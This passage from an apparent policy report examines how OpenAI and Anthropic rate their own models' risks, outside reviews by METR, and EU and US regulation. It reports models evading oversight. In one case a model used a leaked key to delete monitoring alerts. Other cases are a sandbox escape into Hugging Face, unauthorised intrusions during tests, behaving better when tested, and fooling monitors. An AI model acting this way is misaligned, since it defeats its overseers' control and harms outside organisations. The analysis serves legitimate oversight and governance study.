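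OpenAI had applied a stricter standard to hacking, where failing to rule out the ability was enough for a High rating. That standard would probably have triggered the misalignment safeguards too. In its system card, OpenAI described the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model set off alerts that stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used the key to enter the alert system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake and later fixed this, but the episode looks a lot like the risk described in the framework.

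Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. However, the tasks were short, and the testers had told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly. These results don't prove that the model could have run a long attack by itself, but that would be hard to rule out.

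The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further, writing that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. That seems a little too strong, given the argument from purpose. OpenAI's evidence about autonomy is the weaker part of its defence.

The accusation also has gaps. The disputed clause concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to the public wouldn't by itself breach it. A prosecutor would need to show that OpenAI was also using the model widely in-house, which OpenAI's reported defence didn't dispute. The prosecutor would then have to say which safeguards would have been enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard Zach Stein-Perlman called "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

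### When the rated company writes the rule

A risk rating protects people only through the duties attached to it, and a company that can narrow those duties afterwards has less reason to avoid a high rating. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its rating with this in mind, but a reviewer who checked only the rating would have found it cautious and might have looked no further.

Keysight and Dermanostic also chose convenient readings of unclear words, but other people had written those words, and a government department or a court eventually rejected the readings. OpenAI was interpreting a clause it had written itself. Its Safety Advisory Group helped judge that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the relevant autonomy, and OpenAI published its clarification of the clause alongside the model, whereas an exporter can't clarify the control list in the paperwork for a shipment.

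SB 53 allows developers to change their frameworks, so OpenAI could have amended the clause before the release. The Midas Project argued that it should at least have clarified it. With an amendment, everyone would have known that the promise was now narrower, and critics could have objected before the model came out. OpenAI instead reinterpreted the clause, leaving the stricter wording on its website while following a looser version.

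SB 53 lets the attorney general bring such a dispute before a judge, which nobody could do when the frameworks were purely voluntary. In contract cases, courts sometimes read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. If a California court did the same with safety frameworks, ambiguity would become a risk for the developer. No court appears to have decided this yet. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

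### The second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under California's law. The document has three tiers for cyber risk, and its definitions of tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the older definitions of High and Critical. The duties are much less specific. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The document has no equivalent of the disputed clause and no promise to halt development at the top cyber tier. It treats loss of control as a separate risk but describes most of the tiers for that risk as exploratory. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates.

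The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI (2026) described it as including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". If a critic made the Midas Project's accusation about a model released in June, OpenAI could answer that the promise was never part of its legal framework. The critic could reply that, according to the new document, the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", but this would be harder to argue than the February case.

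OpenAI has not linked the new document to the dispute. It also needed a public summary of its safety practices for the EU's code of practice, and that alone could explain why it wrote the document.

### Hugging Face and Astra

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from a locked-down test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston's response that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now".

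These were later models, so the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability in February. But it shows that a model getting past OpenAI's containment, the danger described beside the disputed clause, was realistic within months.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, rather than covering every training run and every use of its models with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol, and it estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. It also requires stronger sandboxes. The framework lists AI monitoring and sandboxing as examples of safeguards against a misaligned model, so OpenAI now applies to its stronger models the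 kind of protection it said in February it was not required to provide.

The attack also led to a dispute about the rating. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 as High, but several experts told Nolan that the models involved appeared to be Critical. Johnston agreed, but noted that the definition of Critical refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have demonstrated. The definition's alternative test has no such requirement. A model meets it by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy against a hardened target, given a general goal, so the experts' argument is stronger under that test. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the Critical standard.

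On 1 September OpenAI gave a different model, Astra, its first Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests had confirmed the company's August suspicion about the model. The framework calls for a halt at this level, but only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. By mid-August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while letting some Astra work continue under the new security rules. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, which OpenAI also decides.

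In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it was still promising an update, and its September announcement linked to the 2025 version.

### California sues under older laws

When Nolan asked about the Midas Project's accusation in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August the office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September it subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

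Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI had asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, so that developers can spot serious incidents. OpenAI was already installing such monitoring, so the change would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival that had none. Even so, a legal duty would not depend on how OpenAI worded or interpreted its own framework.

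California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, but does not mention SB 53 in the caption or the introduction. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

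One allegation, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", comes close to what SB 53 prohibits. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of them. But the state doesn't need SB 53 to bring the case, and the older laws may suit it better because SB 53 provides for a capped fine, while the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged danger.

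On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that it would let four outside organisations examine its models' alignment and its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Assessors with that access could test a claim that a model lacks long-range autonomy, though their results wouldn't settle what the February clause means. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on that clause by early December 2026.

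## Anthropic's ratings of its own models and METR's review

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Nine months later, OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-5.3-Codex and hacking. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was also unsure whether its models had reached a more serious biology threshold, but this time it rated them below it.

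### How test results become a rating

Anthropic assessed Opus 4 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that reached a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

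Anthropic's staff ran trials in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model's help. Experts also probed the model for dangerous knowledge, and staff gave it written and automated tests in virology and laboratory work. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold.

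The tests on Opus 4 were inconclusive, and Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. In a press report preserved by Longterm Wiki, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said of a user trying to make something like COVID that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

### The biology ratings since then

In November 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross the next biology threshold, then called CBRN-4, but acknowledged doubts. Part of that threshold was the ability to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to first-tier standard, according to dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025), a personal blog that quotes the system card. The blogger pointed out that a model could fall short of this and still help a state's programme a great deal.

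Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic judges that its recent models have generally reached CB-1. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model probably crossed that threshold. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and did the same with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

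CB-2 is harder to judge. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also rated Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, because it judged that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It held that view "with some uncertainty".

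In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic responded to uncertainty with a high rating in 2025 and a low one in 2026. The two decisions may be consistent, because Anthropic might have thought CB-2 capability was much less likely in Mythos 5 than the lower level of capability was in Opus 4. But it has given no probabilities, so outsiders can't tell how uncertain it must now be to give a high rating.

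The lower rating has also mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5. Anthropic explained that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that blocking the whole subject let it offer the model to users in other fields. It kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. Biologists therefore faced some of the drawbacks of over-classification, even though Anthropic had not given the model the higher rating.

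### What version 3 of the policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the overall danger from its models with their safeguards in place. If a new model is significantly more capable than the last, Anthropic must explain how the new model affects the previous report.

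Anthropic also gave up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed this among his criticisms of the company in October 2026, and chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

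The wording of the higher biology threshold has changed too.

| Version of the policy | What the higher threshold described |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (CBRN-4) | In part, raising a second-tier state weapons programme to first-tier standard |
| 3, before the May 2026 rewording (CB-2) | Assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
| 3.3 (CB-2) | Functionally substituting for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |

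ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, reports that Anthropic called the last change a clarification. The new wording gives testers something more definite to look for than "assisting", but it also sounds harder to reach. Anthropic was using it by late May 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.8, before Mythos 5. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic would have struggled to explain why a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers did not meet the threshold, though "well-resourced" and "moderately resourced" may describe different groups.

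Anthropic reworded the threshold openly and before rating Mythos 5, which is better practice than OpenAI's reinterpretation of its own clause in February. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this to keep the model below the threshold. But "below the higher threshold" had different meanings for Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5, so a reader can't use the series of ratings to follow how dangerous the models have become.

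### What 153 novices could and couldn't show

The most direct way to test for CB-1 is to give novices a model and a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) did this with 153 novices, randomly assigned to work with AI models or with only the internet on laboratory tasks that together represented virus work. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

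This result suggests that written tests can overstate how much a model helps with lab work. A model may answer virology questions well while its user still contaminates the samples. Kaplan's warning in May 2025 rested on Anthropic's modelling, and the trial gives some reason to think that models of that period helped beginners less than their test scores implied.

The trial was too small to show that the AI models were useless. Fewer than ten people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the researchers would probably have missed even a true doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6, which a regulator could read as reassuring or alarming.

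The trial also does not show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious about Opus 4. The company had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger, and a trial with such a wide range of plausible effects would not have ruled it out either.

The trial provides very little evidence about later models. The models tested were already well out of date when the researchers published in February 2026. Later models may give better advice, notice a beginner's mistakes in a photograph, or do more of the planning themselves. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had since seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which suggests the opposite of what the trial found, although a company's description of its own results is weaker evidence than a published trial.

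The trial also doesn't bear on CB-2. To test for that, Anthropic would need to see whether a capable team with the model could manage without a world-leading expert, and there are few suitable people to recruit. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 rating, MCNAIR found that Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR could identify was an RNA design task from the release of Opus 4.8 in May. Tests with people take months to organise, and Anthropic has been releasing new models much faster than that.

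Outside review can be just as slow. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report and published its findings in July, by which time Anthropic already had more capable models. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), SecureBio received the unredacted risk report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions. SecureBio agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible for known weapons, and low with considerable uncertainty for novel ones.

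### A safeguard with an eleven-month gap

The risk from releasing a model depends on its safeguards, even though its ability to help make a weapon does not. Anthropic had to revise its rating of the risk from known weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls the revision a quiet retroactive change. FLIR described a safeguard it had never built, whereas Anthropic had one and seems not to have noticed the gap. In both cases, the people relying on the rating thought they had more protection than they did.

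### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers misalignment. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had rated the risk "very low" in February, and it wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It also thought a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned in nearly all situations without Anthropic knowing, partly because of its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. Testers could easily miss a model that misbehaved only in particular circumstances, but Anthropic expected little harm from this and thought that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

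Anthropic listed several weaknesses in this case. Models might recognise tests more often than it believed and behave better during them. METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic also noted that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. It had Claude review the risk assessment too, but that review was hardly independent, because the assessment concerned whether Claude can be trusted.

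Anthropic bases some of its model ratings on comparisons with earlier models. It rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. Any error in the Fable 5 rating would carry over to the Opus 5 rating, as RTX's old export codes did.

### Why METR agreed with the rating but not the argument

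*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is METR's assessment of this case. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material the company had removed from the public one, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

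METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

How long a low rating will last depends on the reason for it. If Anthropic's models are safe because it trained them well or can reliably catch them misbehaving, the next model might be safe for the same reason. But if they are safe because they can't yet cause a catastrophe, the case for a low rating weakens with each more capable model.

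春夏冬 describes METR's objections in more detail. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities to judge whether a model could evade monitoring when used inside the company. METR considered this a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because the benchmark missed some tactics that models had since used in real incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. At least one incident was also consistent with the kind of hidden, situation-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, and METR thought this cast doubt on that whole argument.

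METR recommended that Anthropic have people attack the monitoring system from end to end to look for ways past it. It also wanted Anthropic to consider how a model might undermine the company's safety decisions.

### The examples the public didn't see

The internal report described past cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded to them. After reading these accounts, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also became more worried about two ways a model might sabotage safety research. METR urged Anthropic to publish four pieces of the information that Anthropic had withheld.

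Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details of how a monitor failed, since they could help someone evade it. But the public report made the safeguards look better than the full record did, and readers could not have discovered this themselves. An outside reviewer who saw only the public report would presumably have been more reassured than METR was.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August, after collecting more transcripts to share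 with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic was searching past tests, which is different from the internal monitoring that METR criticised, but the episode shows that preparing for an outside review can expose a mistake before the reviewer has looked at anything.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detailed reply to the October review. Five days before the review came out, the company announced that six METR staff would get roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and could publish without Anthropic's approval. METR's reviewers had started work before the announcement and did not have this access.

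### Right answer, weak grounds

A rating can be correct even if the evidence for it is poor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerously misaligned, and that a developer's assessment rates 95% of the safe models as low-risk, but also 60% of the dangerous ones. It will give low ratings to 855 safe models and 60 dangerous ones, so those ratings will be right about 93% of the time. This is only slightly better than assuming that every model is safe, which would be right 90% of the time. If the assessment gave low ratings to only 5% of the dangerous models, those ratings would be right more than 99% of the time.

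Both assessments would score well if judged only on whether their ratings turned out correct. But METR also considered how Anthropic had reached its conclusion, and it objected to the method while accepting the result. FLIR's sensor likewise kept its civilian rating despite a misleading application, though METR did not accuse Anthropic of misleading anyone.

METR had drawn the same distinction in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on models that automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own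 tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Some of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

There is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that on the risk of losing control of AI, companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a company may simply have trained its model to do well on alignment tests.

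### A disputed threshold and redacted evidence

METR became less comfortable with one of Anthropic's ratings after getting more access. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and that METR's external testing was consistent with this. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published on 5 November after seeing extensive internal data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

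These findings could both be correct, since a model can be a worse researcher than Anthropic's engineers and still speed up their work enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic had also changed this threshold since its February report. Still, METR's finding is the closest thing in this record to an outside expert telling Anthropic that it may have under-classified its models, and METR needed access to confidential data to reach it.

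Outsiders, in turn, can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

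## Self-rating in the EU AI Act and US export controls on AI models

METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence because the company agreed to show it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand such evidence from developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, companies still make the first rating themselves for AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and for the most powerful general-purpose models. The United States planned a self-rating rule for AI models in January 2025 and then dropped it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, although it had no published system for rating them.

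### Systems that a provider rates as not high-risk

The AI Act lists fields, including hiring, education and border control, in which AI systems normally count as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must then meet requirements on matters such as risk management and testing. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out four ways to qualify:

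- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Suppose a provider sells software to recruiters. A version that converts every CV to the same layout performs a narrow procedural task. A version that scores applicants is high-risk because it profiles them. A third version highlights passages that seem relevant to the job, and the provider could call this preparatory work. But if recruiters read only the highlighted passages, the software influences who gets an interview, and the provider may not know that recruiters use it this way.

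As with class I medical devices, no outside body checks this rating before sale. The provider must document its assessment, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the rating must evaluate the system. A provider that made an honest mistake gets time to bring the system into compliance and is fined only if it fails to do so, but one that misclassified the system to avoid the requirements faces a fine in any case.

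The Act therefore treats strategic under-classification more harshly than error, but officials will have to prove which occurred. The written assessment should help them, because the provider has to complete it before the sale and can't invent its reasons afterwards. It will help less against a provider that recorded a plausible argument it didn't believe.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, shortened the registration form for these systems. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for the low rating or list the countries where they sell the system. They must still describe its intended purpose and state which of the four conditions they rely on. Providers keep the full assessment and submit it only if an authority requests it.

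A competitor searching the database might therefore learn that a rival has registered its recruiting software as preparatory work, but not why. That makes it harder for competitors to do what OnlineDoctor did in Hamburg. Even so, the database could give officials a list of products whose makers chose the low rating, which BIS lacks. An authority could randomly sample products from that list and ask for their assessments.

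The sample would miss providers who believe their product is outside the listed fields, because only those relying on Article 6(3) have to register. The Dutch study of health apps suggests this group could be large, since most of the devices it identified had no CE mark.

The amendment also postponed the classification rules and the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Legislators cited late technical standards and slow national preparations. The registration article is outside the postponed sections, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it concerns conclusions that providers reach under Article 6(3), which doesn't apply until December 2027, so providers may have little to register before then.

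Some providers will not need the exception. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from the high-risk duties until its provider significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type. A company that launched hiring software for private employers in November 2027 would not need the exception unless it significantly changed the design.

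For AI inside regulated products, the rating depends partly on whether the AI is a "safety component". The amendment bases this on the provider's stated purpose, much as a medical device's class depends on its maker's description. But a component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended, so the maker of an AI brake controller can't avoid the high rating by calling it a comfort feature.

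Providers have also had to wait for guidance. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that new draft guidelines accompanied the final text of the amendment in July.

### General-purpose models and the computing threshold

The AI Act's second self-rating concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

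The developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps the stricter rating. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment only after six months.

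An exporter can choose EAR99 and ship without first having to persuade anyone, whereas a developer above the computing threshold has to persuade the Commission in order to avoid the stricter category. Doubtful cases should therefore tend to be over-classified. The developer still does the first calculation, but it has less room to choose a convenient interpretation than Keysight had with "directly related".

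A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) the model processes. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and its developer would have to notify the Commission. With 8 trillion tokens, the figure would be 0.96 × 10^25, just under the threshold, although the two models would probably have similar abilities.

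A developer could therefore plan its training to finish just below the threshold, much as FLIR and its partner designed a fee to get under the 25% limit. Tech Policy Press makes this point about computing thresholds in general, and adds that further training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold. The Commission can respond by changing the threshold or by designating a model that falls below it.

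The category is also very broad. A model far above the computing threshold gets the same label as one just over it, so the label can't show whether a model has reached Anthropic's higher biology threshold or OpenAI's Critical level. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The computing rule decides which models get this extra scrutiny, but in practice the developer still makes the first judgement on the harder question of how much its model would help someone build a weapon.

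### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand a developer's documents and evaluate the model if they are insufficient. It can ask for access to the model or its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue), whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission could test a developer's claim directly, whereas BIS asked FLIR only for confirmation.

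Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed the incidents in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

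Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Virkkunen said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring. This suggests the Commission is more interested in how the companies contained their models than in whether they rated them correctly.

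Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The companies can argue that their tests were internal, and that a model's unplanned escape doesn't make an internal test a real-world one.

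The Commission has a reasonable answer, at least for models already on sale. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would mean little if everything that happened during it were exempt. The answer is weaker for the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack. If the exemption covers unreleased models, the Commission's powers begin only after the stage at which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

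### From ECCN 4E091 to the June withdrawal

In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have brought AI models into the older system of export codes. It created ECCN 4E091, a Commerce Control List entry for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Developers would have classified their own models, as Photonics classified its lasers.

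The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. It had promised a replacement, but the form was unclear, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's commentary *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. With a computing threshold, developers would at least have known in advance which models the government wanted to control.

The government's next major step did not rely on such a threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes this as part of what had become, in practice, a licensing system. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, calls the measure a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A ban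 on foreigners may have led to a full withdrawal because a company can't easily tell which of its online customers are foreign.

The reason for the order is less clear. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the order was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. The article calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government relied on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. It adds that the administration's bad relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials were acting on safety grounds.

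On this account, government officials judged the danger, apparently using evidence from another company. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so a setback for Anthropic could both hurt and help it. Its report may have been accurate and important. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place, so a serious jailbreak would have weakened the case for releasing it. But a jailbreak bypasses the safeguards, so it wouldn't show that Anthropic had underrated the model's abilities.

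BIS had previously restricted sales by a single company, FLIR, in 2017. But FLIR's products already had entries on a published control list, so the company could compare their specifications with the text. Transformer argues that in June the government used export law for something it wasn't designed to do.

### A framework the public can't read

An executive order, also from June, called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare, the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations vetted by the government.

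The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Tech Policy Press asks whether a computing figure or a classified assessment of abilities decides which models it covers. Developers could rate their own models using a computing figure, which they can calculate alone, but officials would decide under a classified assessment.

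Secrecy may be justified for some test details, since they could help an attacker. It's harder to justify for the basic rule about who rates a model and what a high rating requires, because outsiders who can't see that rule can't tell whether a developer or an official has misclassified a model.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Developers would probably still make the first assessment under all three, because they have the model first. The proposals differ mainly in who checks that assessment.

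| Proposal | Who would check the developer | Main limit or delay |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors, in the version introduced in July, and the new regulator | No binding federal safety standards in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | Release waits for an official decision |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

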